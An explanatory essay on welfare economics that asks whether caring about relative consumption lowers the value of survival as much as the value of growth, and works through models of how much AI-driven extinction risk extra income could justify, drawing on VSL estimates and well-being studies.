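# Does caring about relative consumption lower the value of survival as much as the value of growth?

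## What are relative-consumption preferences, and how is a life valued in money?

A person has relative-consumption preferences if their welfare depends both on how much they consume and on how that compares with what other people consume. Economists have mostly used the idea to study taxes, saving and working hours, but it also bears on how to weigh the benefits and risks of advanced AI, which may make people much richer but may also carry some risk of human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much of that risk the extra income could justify. If people care about their relative position, growth that lifts everyone together is worth less to them than the income figures suggest, because nobody moves ahead of anybody else. This alone would lower the risk worth accepting. But part of the value of being alive may also come from people's standing among others, and extinction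 ends those comparisons, so status concerns might shrink the loss from extinction too. If they shrink the gain and the loss in the same proportion, the acceptable risk does not change.

It is uncertain how much comparison with others will matter in a very rich economy. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that status and exclusivity matter more once people have met their basic needs. But Stevenson reports in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that well-being rises with the logarithm of income at a similar rate within and between countries, which fits poorly with the view that people care only about outdoing their compatriots.

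### Welfare that depends on other people's consumption

A person's own consumption is c, and C is the average consumption of their reference group, the people they compare themselves with. Utility, the number economists use for how well off someone is, depends on both and is written U(c, C). U_c is the gain in utility from one more dollar of own consumption with C held fixed, and U_C is the change in utility when C rises by one dollar with c held fixed. U_C is negative for someone who minds falling behind.

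The degree of positionality, α, is the share of the benefit of an extra dollar that comes from being better off relative to others. For a person with average consumption, so that c = C,

α = −U_C / U_c.

The ratio α = −U_C/U_c is the share of an extra dollar's value to its owner that comes from moving up relative to others. *Discounting and Relative Consumption* (Johansson-Stenman and Sterner, 2013) assumes that relative position stays the same when a person and everyone else gain equal amounts. A person must then lose as much position when everyone else gains a dollar as they win when they alone gain one, so −U_C measures the positional part of U_c. The share ranges from α = 0, where the person makes no comparisons, to α = 1, where only comparison counts and an extra dollar for everybody is worth nothing. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner,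 2023) puts the average α from survey experiments between 0.2 and 0.6.

For example, if utility takes the simple form U = c − αC with α = 0.4, and everyone consumes $100 a day, each person's utility is 100 − 40 = 60.

- One person gets a raise of $10 and the others get nothing. That person's utility goes to 110 − 40 = 70, a gain of 10.
- Everyone gets a raise of $10. Each person's utility goes to 110 − 44 = 66, a gain of 6.

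Per dollar, then, a raise for one person is worth U_c to that person, and a raise for everyone is worth U_c + U_C = (1 − α)U_c to each person. When only one person gets the raise, other people bear the loss of 4. If 1,000 others compare themselves with the person who gets the raise, the $10 lifts the average each of them looks at by one cent. That is a loss of 0.004 for each of them, and 1,000 such losses add up to 4.

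Researchers can estimate α by asking people to choose between imaginary societies. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) gives an example. In one society a person earns $2,500 a month and the average is $3,000; in the other the person earns $2,040 and the average is $2,000. Someone who finds the two equally good would give up $460 of income to have the average fall by $1,000, and so has an α of 0.46. (If people compare by ratio instead of difference, the same indifference implies an α of 0.5.) The researchers gave choices like this to 325 students at the University of Costa Rica, who had to choose on behalf of an imagined grandchild. The mean α was 0.45 with the ratio form and 0.40 with the difference form. Most students were far from the mean, however, with 44 percent having an α below 0.1 and 31 percent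 answering as if only position mattered. The researchers suspect that some of them used a simple rule to get through a tiring exercise.

Using a plain average for C is a simplification. Akay and Martinsson (2012) point out in *Positional Concerns through the Life Cycle* that nobody knows exactly whom a given person compares themselves with. Researchers often just assume it is people of similar age or education in the same region. The average may also be the wrong measure. In the experiment behind *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), participants earned money and could spend it on digital decals, whose only use was that their peers could see them. Comparison with the simple average gave no meaningful predictions of what they bought. C will stay an average here because that result covers only one artificial good in one laboratory, and the models of growth and extinction need a single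 number for other people's consumption.

### From small risks to the value of a life

Economists value a life by looking at what people pay for small reductions in risk, or accept for small increases, rather than what they would pay to avoid certain death. Suppose each of 10,000 people pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they pay $10 million and, on average, one death is prevented. The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is therefore $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in risk gives the same figure ($1,000 ÷ 0.0001).

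In an interview with Marketplace (2019), the economist Kip Viscusi used the same numbers in the other direction, saying that American workers earn on average about $1,000 a year more for taking on a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job. Much of the evidence comes from wage differences like this. The best-paid jobs also tend to be safe, so researchers have to adjust for education, experience, industry and many other factors to measure the extra pay for danger. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 studies of pay for deadly risks from ten countries and found that estimates from the American labor-market studies were typically between $4 million and $9 million per life, in the prices of the time.

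The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) misleads people. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses it to judge pollution rules, and the agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* stresses that the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The rate changes at larger risks, because a person who has already paid a lot for safety has less left to spend, so each further dollar matters more to them.

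For a comparison with economic growth, it helps to convert the VSL into a value per year of life and divide that by one year's consumption. The result is the life-year ratio, v. A VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, which Jones divides by American consumption of about $40,000 per person to get a ratio of roughly six.

In terms of utility the ratio has a simple form. Suppose a person pays a small sum x for a small extra chance p of living through one more year, and suppose that being dead has a utility of zero. The payment costs them x · U_c, since each dollar they hand over would have bought them U_c. It brings them p · U, the extra chance times the whole utility of a year alive. They will pay until the two are equal, which happens when x/p = U/U_c. That is the value of the year in dollars, and dividing by consumption gives

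v = U / (U_c · c).

How much people pay for safety therefore depends on how good it is to be alive, in total, and how good it is to have one more dollar. *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations* (Hammitt, 2017) sets out the general version of the model, which also allows for people who care about what they leave to their heirs. In it, the VSL is the utility gained by surviving divided by the expected utility of a marginal dollar. Richer people have a higher VSL in this model partly because they gain more utility from surviving and partly because a dollar matters less to them. We can't work out from the VSL alone how much of the difference comes from each.

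When people care about relative consumption, the denominator depends on whether one person or everyone gives up consumption. A worker who takes lower pay for a safer job, while the neighbors' pay stays the same, loses goods and also falls behind the neighbors. U_c includes both losses, and dividing by it gives the private life-year ratio. If everyone gave up pay together, nobody would fall behind, so each dollar given up would lower utility by only (1 − α)U_c. Dividing by this smaller amount gives the social life-year ratio, which is 1/(1 − α) times the private one.

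### Why death gets a utility of zero

The zero assigned to death in that calculation is what Jones calls "a free normalization", and it doesn't imply that death is harmless. Expected-utility theory represents a person's choices among risky options by numbers whose zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding the same constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the choices they represent unchanged, a standard result covered in Fishburn (2018), *Utility Theory and Decision Theory*. A decision about survival depends on the gap between the numbers for being alive and being dead, which is easiest to read when one of them is zero.

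Once we set the utility of death to zero, we can't also choose the utility of being alive. It has to be positive for a person to want to live, and how far above zero it lies is a fact about that person. Some common formulas give the wrong result without an adjustment. If U were −1/c, for example, every level of consumption would give a negative number, and even a billionaire would be better off dead. Economists fix this by adding a positive constant, b, for the value of being alive beyond what the consumption formula gives.

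In most of economics b makes no difference, because choices between bundles of goods depend only on differences in utility. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, credit Sherwin Rosen with the observation that b matters a great deal once people can affect how long they live. Suppose U = b + log c, with consumption measured so that today's average is 1. For an average person, log c is then 0 and the marginal value of consumption is 1, so v equals b. Compare two such people, one with a b of 6 and the other with a b of 3. They would make the same choice between any two salaries, or any two gambles over salaries, as long as the choice didn't affect their chance of survival. Yet the first would pay twice as much as the second for a slightly safer job. Only choices that involve a risk of death reveal the difference in b, which is why models of extinction risk rely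 so heavily on the VSL.

### Why only the ratio has meaning

Once the utility of death is set to zero, only the unit of utility remains free to choose. This creates a problem for the question as people naturally ask it: "Do status concerns devalue survival as much as they devalue growth?" The question seems to ask for the sizes of two drops in value. Measuring either drop requires comparing the utility of someone who cares about relative consumption with the utility of someone who does not, and their choices do not determine a common unit.

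An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. Ann doesn't compare her consumption with other people's. Ben and Cleo both have α = 0.4, but Cleo gets less out of being alive than Ben does. All three have average consumption, which is again measured in units of today's yearly average.

| | A year of being alive | Extra consumption, per unit, for this person alone | Extra consumption, per unit, for everyone | Being alive ÷ extra for everyone |
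|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Ben, with all his utilities multiplied by 5/3 | 10 | 1.67 | 1 | 10 |
| Cleo | 3.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 |

On Ben's original scale, he values shared growth 40 percent less than Ann does and survival as much as she does. On the rescaled version, he values shared growth as much as she does and survival two-thirds more. Both scales describe the same choices in every situation, so neither can be the true account of how comparison has affected him. The last column is the same on any scale, because Ben would always give up more shared growth than Ann for the same gain in everyone's safety.

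Some people think that happiness has a real unit, and that we could in principle say whether Ben's life contains as much of it as Ann's. They may be right, but using that unit would not change any choice Ben made for people like himself between growth and the risk of extinction. Such a choice weighs the value of being alive against the value of extra consumption, and changing the unit multiplies both by the same factor.

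"Devalued as much" can therefore mean only that the ratio of the two values is the same with comparisons as without them. Cleo fits that description and Ben does not, though they are equally positional, so we need evidence about the ratio as well as α. If Ann, Ben and Cleo each bought safety while their neighbors did not, we would observe private life-year ratios of 6 for Ann, 6 for Ben and 3.6 for Cleo. If people with α = 0.4 paid alone and considered their position when they did, a measured ratio of 6 would suggest that they are like Ben.

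## How much extinction risk is AI growth worth when comparisons are ignored?

In the simpler of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses only how long to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). A person's utility depends only on their own consumption. Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. T therefore measures how heavily society uses the AI, with "years" as a convenient unit.

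### When to stop

Suppose society has already used the AI for a while and is considering one more year. With probability δ, everyone loses U, the whole utility of being alive, in every future year. Otherwise consumption goes up by g · c, and each extra dollar is worth U_c. The extra year is worth the risk as long as

δ · U < g · c · U_c.

Dividing both sides by c · U_c makes the left side δ times the life-year ratio v(c), so society should continue until v(c) = g/δ. Population size and the discount rate both cancel because the people who would gain from growth are the same people who would die, and the gain and the loss last equally long.

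Jones sets v at about 6, the figure from the previous section, which is based on a $10 million VSL and consumption of $40,000. He sets g at 10 percent, five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years, as a deliberately optimistic assumption about AI. He tries 1 and 2 percent a year for δ, values he calls "completely made up".

At δ = 2 percent, g/δ is 5. The life-year ratio, v, is already 6, so society should never use the AI. At δ = 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. The answer switches at a hazard of 10 percent divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent a year, whatever the curvature of utility (γ). Below that hazard, curvature determines how quickly v rises and therefore how long society should keep using the AI.

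For γ = 1, utility is b + log c, where b is the constant for the value of being alive. For γ > 1, it is b − c^(1−γ)/(γ−1). Jones picks b separately for each γ so that v is 6 at today's consumption, which is set to 1. The results below use δ = 1 percent.

| Curvature (γ) | Life-year ratio at consumption c | Years of use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
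| 1 | 6 + log c | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In the first row, log c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 percent a year, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1 percent annual hazard is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. Under logarithmic utility, then, a 55-fold rise in consumption is worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. For comparison, American incomes have grown about 18-fold since 1870. In the second row, 7c − 1 reaches 10 when c is only 11/7.

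These answers are sensitive to v as well as to δ. In a later paper, Jones puts American consumption in 2023 at $56,000 per person, which would lower v to about 4.5 with the same $10 million VSL. Under logarithmic utility and δ = 2 percent, the recommendation would then change from never using the AI to using it for about five years, with a 10 percent chance of extinction. At δ = 1 percent, the accepted chance of extinction would rise from 33 to 43 percent. Jones also points out that poorer people have a lower v and would gamble more readily. Under logarithmic utility and δ = 2 percent, anyone who consumes less than about 37 percent of the American average has a v below 5 and would want at least some use of the AI.

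### Why curvature matters so much

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to a utility that starts at 6, so utility can grow without limit. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. The first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and no amount of consumption can raise utility above 7. Unlimited consumption would therefore add only a sixth to the value of being alive at today's standard of living. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 forever would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of dying in exchange for an immediate jump to 7.

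In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI or doesn't, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The risk cutoff is the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. Consumption grows at 2 percent a year even without AI, which makes adoption less attractive than in the one-in-seven example. Jones discounts future utility at 2 percent a year, half of it for ordinary mortality. For γ = 2, the discounted sum of utility is then 325 without AI, about 342 with growth of 10 percent, and 350 with infinite consumption from the first day. The cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent, for infinite consumption and 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent, so growth of 10 percent provides most of the possible benefit. With γ = 3, the two cutoffs fall to 2.6 and 1.9 percent.

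The cutoffs are far higher when utility is logarithmic (γ = 1) or close to it. At γ = 1.01, the cutoff is 35 percent for growth of 10 percent and 93 percent for infinite consumption. At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain death, a result that Jones finds "unappealing". All these figures assume that AI does not change ordinary death rates; the cutoffs are much higher if it also lengthens life.

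Most estimates of γ are above 1, which favors the cautious results. But economists usually estimate it from choices about consumption, such as how much people save when interest rates change. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) warn that nobody knows whether the same number applies to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They still use this standard utility function, as Jones does.

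### The same curvature with a different value of life

Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for everyone would accept in exchange for "transformative AI", meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that the economy grows at 1.75 percent a year if AI does not take over major decisions, and at 5 to 40 percent if it does. In their baseline case, with 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and a γ of 1.5, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would want AI only if humanity could expect at least another 196 years. If the risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would reject AI outright.

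A cutoff of 0.28 percent is far below Jones's figures, even though γ = 1.5 lies between his first two cases and growth is three times as fast. Much of the difference comes from how the papers value life. Jones chooses b to match what people pay for safety, while Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence consumption level of 1. Setting today's consumption to about 47,000 reproduces their published cutoffs, which suggests that they measured consumption in dollars a year. Life would then stop being worth living at one dollar a year.

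That choice implies a life-year ratio of about 430 when γ is 1.5. At $47,000 a year, one year of life would be worth about $20 million, twice what American agencies usually assign to a whole life. The table shows the implied ratio for three values of γ, and how the cutoff changes if b is set so that v is 6, with growth and discount rates at their baseline values.

| Curvature (γ) | Cutoff in Growiec and Prettner | Implied life-year ratio | Cutoff with a life-year ratio of 6 |
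|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

In the last column, higher curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but by a factor of about seven instead of tens of thousands. The near-zero cutoffs therefore give little guidance on how much risk people would accept, judged by their willingness to pay for safety. Someone might still defend the cutoffs by arguing that a year at subsistence is worth nothing and that utility flattens out that fast above it, but they would have to explain why workers accept dangerous jobs for so little extra pay.

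### Paying to reduce the risk

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would give up to make AI safe. For this question they use logarithmic utility, which implies a life-year ratio much closer to Jones's. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. With a v of 6, the figure would still be about 80 percent. These figures are high largely because the assumed growth of 30 percent a year makes the future that extinction would destroy so valuable.

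Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, takes it as given that someone will develop AI and looks for the best level of spending on safety. His starting point is that a $10 million VSL implies a willingness to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, more than a year's GDP per person. Whether to spend that much depends on what the money can achieve. At the best level of spending,

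s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life,

where s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is a multiple of one year's consumption, about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the product is 0.018, so spending should be nearly 2 percent of GDP.

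Jones's full calculation puts the best level of spending higher, at 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations. It assumes that the risk comes once, after those ten years, that half of it is removable, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With a VSL of $5 million, the baseline figure drops from 15.8 to 8.3 percent.

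Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that the usual VSL is a good guide to what societies will pay to prevent extinction, since it is based on risks to individuals. She tests it against American spending on asteroid defense. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For a population of 340 million, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

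If people valued their lives at $0.75 million with 30 years left, a year of life would be worth $25,000 to them, less than half of what they consume in it. That valuation is hard to explain, since a year of life brings at least the enjoyment of that year's consumption. It seems more likely, as Chevalier also suggests, that voters struggle with tiny probabilities and that countries leave others to pay for asteroid defense because it protects everyone. Her figure is better evidence about how governments will behave than about how much survival is worth.

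### Could faster growth be safer?

The discussion so far has assumed that more growth means more risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this trade-off is "typically illusory". Their main argument concerns what they call state risk, the danger that comes from having a technology around, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens. State risk builds up with every year spent at a dangerous level of technology, so reaching a safer level sooner reduces the total. Halting progress would keep the yearly risk constant, and even a small yearly risk that never goes away will eventually bring a catastrophe.

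This works only if progress leads to a safer world, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less and survival is worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. If γ is above 1 and policy responds well, the yearly risk first rises and then falls quickly enough that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. In their illustration, the risk today is 0.1 percent a year and the long-run chance of survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path of technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten dangerous years.

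The argument is weaker for transition risk, the danger of developing something new. If each new technology carries its own chance of disaster, developing the same technologies sooner doesn't change the total risk. In Jones's first model, with g = 10 percent and δ = 1 percent, each 10 percent of growth brings a 1 percent risk however fast it comes, and stopping is the only way to avoid further risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stopping completely is always safest when all risk is transition risk.

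Their result also requires all technology to speed up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and long-run survival goes from possible to impossible. A burst of AI progress that leaves safety research and regulation behind may resemble this example more than balanced growth. But AI might also speed up safety research.

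In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Up to that rate, faster growth also makes society safer, so the choice to grow faster doesn't depend on the life-year ratio. The ratio matters only beyond that rate, where faster growth reduces safety.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes both kinds of danger in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and the development of stronger models. Slowing development doesn't by itself make each step forward less dangerous, and it adds months of exposure to the models already in use. It helps by allowing more safety research in the meantime. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control, a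 figure taken from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the original development path later. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep the monthly danger under a set limit, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't convert the risk and the lost services into a common unit, so the model can't be used to judge whether the reduction in risk is worth the lost services.

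### What the models leave out

Other recent papers question parts of the setup. Jones and the others ask what a planner should do, but companies and countries in a race may not behave like one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which competitors don't stop even when the risk of catastrophe for everyone is higher. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that someone who expects that humanity may die out cares less about the future, and so has less reason to invest in preventing extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If it might not, the stopping rule should use a lower hazard.

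None of the welfare calculations by Jones, Growiec and Prettner, or Trammell and Aschenbrenner includes relative consumption, and Gan's measure of value counts only the services that customers receive. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) criticizes models of growth and AI risk for judging outcomes only by consumption, total utility or survival. Ruan also expects that positional goods, whose value depends on others having less, may stay scarce when AI makes much else abundant, but does not formally model how that would affect the acceptable extinction risk.

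Adding comparisons to Jones's stopping rule takes more than a new utility function, because his v of 6 is the value of a year of life to one person, as a multiple of that person's annual consumption, while the growth on the other side of his equation goes to everyone.

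## What is lost when comparisons end because everyone has died?

Someone could defend leaving Jones's answers as they are with the following argument:

1. When everyone's consumption grows in proportion, the share α of an extra dollar's value that comes from moving ahead of others never materializes.
2. The same share α of the value of being alive comes from a person's standing among others.
3. When everyone dies at once, nobody falls behind anybody else, so nobody loses that share.
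4. Growth and survival are therefore each worth only 1 − α times what they seem to be worth to one person. The ratio between them stays the same, and so does the acceptable risk of extinction.

Premise 1 is correct for growth that leaves relative positions unchanged. Premise 2 is the problem, because the degree of positionality, α, is a share of the value of one more dollar, and we can't infer the value of being alive as a whole from it. Someone may care a great deal about earning more than others and still have many other reasons to want to live.

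To check the argument, it helps to split utility into two parts:

U = (1 − α)w(c) + α · s(c/C).

Here w(c) is the value that being alive and consuming c would have for someone who never compared themselves with others. Status utility, s, depends on a person's consumption relative to the average, C. The weight α matches the degree of positionality only if a small increase in one average person's consumption adds as much to s as to w. The forms w = b + log c and s = log(c/C) meet this condition.

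### When status cancels out among equals

If everyone consumes the same amount, c/C is 1 and status utility is log 1 = 0. If Ben, the invented person with α = 0.4, consumes this shared amount and has b = 10, a year of being alive is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to him, with today's average consumption set to 1. Four events would change his utility for the year as follows.

| Event | Change from w | Change from status | Total |
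|---|---|---|---|
| Ben alone consumes 10% more | +0.057 | +0.038 | +0.095 |
| Everyone consumes 10% more | +0.057 | 0 | +0.057 |
| Ben alone dies | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Everyone dies | −6 | 0 | −6 |

Extinction destroys no status utility because there was none to begin with, and growth for everyone creates none. A marginal dollar still looks 1.67 times as valuable to Ben alone as it is to the group, but being alive is worth 6 whether Ben's life or everybody's is at stake. The ratio of the value of being alive to the value of a marginal dollar is therefore still 6 privately and 10 socially.

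The argument's conclusion is still true in one sense. A person with the same w who ignored other people would value a year of life at 10 and an extra unit of consumption for everyone at 1. Ben values them at 6 and 0.6, both 40 percent lower, so the ratio is still 10.

But nobody has measured that 10. Jones's ratio of 6 comes from payments that people make individually. If those people considered their relative position when paying (which economists dispute), the 6 is a private ratio and already includes the lower value of being alive. In that case, only the value of the dollar still needs to be reduced, and lowering the value of Ben's life from 6 to 3.6 as well would apply the same discount to it twice.

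### A constant that choices about income cannot reveal

Status utility need not be zero for an average person. Being an ordinary member of a community may bring respect and a sense of belonging, which would make status utility positive. Or people may compare themselves mostly with those above them, which would make it negative on balance. To allow for both, let average status utility be a constant, k, so that s(1) = k among equals.

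We can't infer k from choices about income. When Ben chooses between two jobs, or between two imaginary societies with different average incomes, k adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect his choice, and neither does b for the same reason.

Choices about safety reveal more, but only the sum of the two. With α = 0.4 and consumption of 1, a year of life is worth 0.6b + 0.4k. Three people could have the following values.

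| b | Average status utility (k) | Value of a year alive | Private life-year ratio | Social life-year ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | −3 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

For the second person, 40 percent of the value of being alive comes from comparison with others. Comparison steadily makes the third person's life worse than it would otherwise be. Yet all three people would make the same choices about salaries, dangerous jobs and the risk of extinction.

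If we hold b fixed, k does make a difference. With b = 10 and k = −3, a year alive is worth 4.8 instead of 6, and the social ratio falls from 10 to 8. Extinction would then be a smaller loss, because it would also end some unhappiness. With k = 3, the social ratio rises to 12. This matters to anyone who calculates the value of life from its parts, for example by estimating how much people enjoy their consumption and then adding or subtracting the effects of comparison.

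A measured VSL already includes k. A worker who accepts lower pay for a safer job is buying more years of their actual life, including its envy and respect. If someone has a b of 10 and a k of −3, they will pay less for safety, and economists will observe a private ratio of 4.8. Subtracting more for the pain of comparison would count that pain twice.

This argument has some limits. People may misjudge how much comparison bothers them from day to day, or fear death for reasons that have little to do with how good their lives are. An average VSL also gives more weight to the rich, who pay more for safety and have fewer people above them to envy. k is constant only if growth doesn't change the spread of consumption, and growth from AI may change it.

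For survival to have no value, so that people would pay nothing to stay alive, k would have to be −15 when b = 10 and α = 0.4. Since log(1/3,300,000) is about −15, average status would have to feel as bad as consuming one three-millionth of what others do.

### The same incomes counted as a loss or a gain

The sign of k depends partly on how one describes a comparison. In *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient*, Yitzhaki (1979) gave a formula for the sociological theory that lacking something hurts more when more of the people around you have it. He treats each dollar of income as something a person can have or lack. A person's relative deprivation is the sum of the gaps between their income and that of everyone richer, divided by the number of people. Their relative satisfaction comes from the dollars they do have, and each dollar counts for less if few other people have it.

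Suppose three people have incomes of 50, 100 and 150. The middle person is 50 behind the richest, so their deprivation is 50/3, or about 16.7. The poorest is 50 behind the middle person and 100 behind the richest, so their deprivation is 150/3, or 50.

| How status is counted | Person with 50 | Person with 100 | Person with 150 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | −50 | 0 | +50 | 0 |
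| Deprivation, as a loss | −50 | −16.7 | 0 | −22.2 |
| Satisfaction, as a gain | +50 | +83.3 | +100 | +77.8 |

Average deprivation equals average income times the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income. Average satisfaction equals average income times one minus the Gini coefficient. Each person's deprivation and satisfaction add up to the average income of 100. If we divide both by average income, they always add up to 1, so someone who wants less deprivation and someone who wants more satisfaction would rank all income distributions alike. But average status utility is negative for the first person and positive for the second. Yitzhaki remarks that either measure gives analogous results. That is true for studying inequality, but not for deciding what extinction would destroy, unless b changes to make up the difference.

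*Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) uses a more flexible formula for status, with one weight on how far a person is behind those who have more and another on how far they are ahead of those who have less. If being ahead feels as good as being behind feels bad, a person's status is proportional to their distance from the average, so status sums to zero across the population. If people compare themselves only with those who have more, nobody's status is above zero, and any inequality makes the average status negative. The average is lower still if people also feel guilty about having more than others, a case Hopkins includes because laboratory experiments have found such preferences.

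A rough calculation suggests that the value of life would not fall by much if people compared themselves only with those who have more. Suppose that half of people have more than Ben and that the Gini coefficient is 0.4. A raise brings Ben closer only to the half who are ahead of him, so deprivation as a share of average income has to count double for the raise to improve his status as much as it does in the logarithmic formula. Average status utility is then −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. Multiplying by α gives a loss of 0.32, about a twentieth of the 6 that a year of life is worth to Ben.

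This covers only the part of k that depends on the gaps between people. A fixed harm or benefit from living among others could be much larger, and no formula based on incomes would measure it.

### What people report about looking up

A good deal of evidence indicates that comparison hurts those who come off worse. Using German survey data, *Direct Evidence for Income Comparisons and Subjective Well-Being across Reference Groups* (CESifo, 2015) finds that when people compare incomes at work, they mostly compare themselves with those who earn more, and that those who think they earn less than their reference group report much lower well-being. Hopkins cites a study of consumption behavior in which people compared themselves only with those above them.

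A review for IZA World of Labor, *Relative deprivation and individual well-being*, links relative deprivation with worse health and lower happiness in countries including China, Germany, South Korea and Britain. It also lists exceptions, such as much of Eastern Europe, where people with richer peers sometimes report being happier, probably because in an unstable economy others' success is a sign of what they may achieve themselves.

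People who compare themselves with those better off don't necessarily have a negative k. *Getting Ahead of the "Joneses"* (Li, 2026) models people who dislike lagging behind their comparison group but gain status from belonging to a better-off one. Someone who moves to an expensive neighborhood may envy the neighbors and still be glad to live there. A survey question about envy would miss the gain in status.

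Changes in inequality hint at how the gains and losses from comparison balance. *Economic inequality is not “bad for everyone”, new research shows* (University of Leicester, 2025) summarizes David Bartram's study of life satisfaction in wealthy countries between 1990 and 2019. When inequality rose, higher earners became more satisfied and lower earners less so, and the average fell slightly. This is roughly what we would expect if comparisons nearly cancel out, leaving a small loss. But rising inequality also changes what people can buy, and the study measures changes in average satisfaction, whereas k is a level.

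The best test of cause and effect comes from Finland. *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* (Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 20,000 people aged 35 to 45 were invited and about 6,600 responded. The researchers asked them to guess their income rank in several groups, then told randomly chosen participants their true rank in one of those groups. People who learned that they ranked higher than they had thought became more satisfied with their income, and people who learned that they ranked lower became less satisfied. The two effects were similar in size, but the second is uncertain because few people had overestimated their rank. The effects on life satisfaction were weaker and imprecise.

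About 90 percent of the participants had underestimated their position in the national income distribution, and the average underestimate across the whole sample was 22 percentage points. This complicates the idea that status sums to zero. One person can move up the true ranking only if another moves down, but people's beliefs about their ranks don't have to balance in this way. If most people think they are further behind than they are, average status utility could be negative even when being ahead feels as good as being behind feels bad. However, the participants were in mid-career, when incomes tend to be high, so the pattern may be weaker among other adults.

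None of these studies can show whether life is worth living, because they compare living people with each other. If a person's life satisfaction falls from 7 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale, we can't tell what share of the value of being alive they have lost without knowing which score is as good as being dead. Researchers call this score the neutral point.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) explains why it is hard to choose a neutral point. If it is 5, midway between satisfied and dissatisfied, extending the lives of the many people who score below 5 would make things worse. If it is 0, no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. Both conclusions seem wrong, and any point between 0 and 5 looks arbitrary.

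The institute, which researches well-being, also asked people this question directly in the pilot survey behind *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*. On average, respondents placed "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3 out of 10, and the point at which they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. The researchers describe the findings as only indicative.

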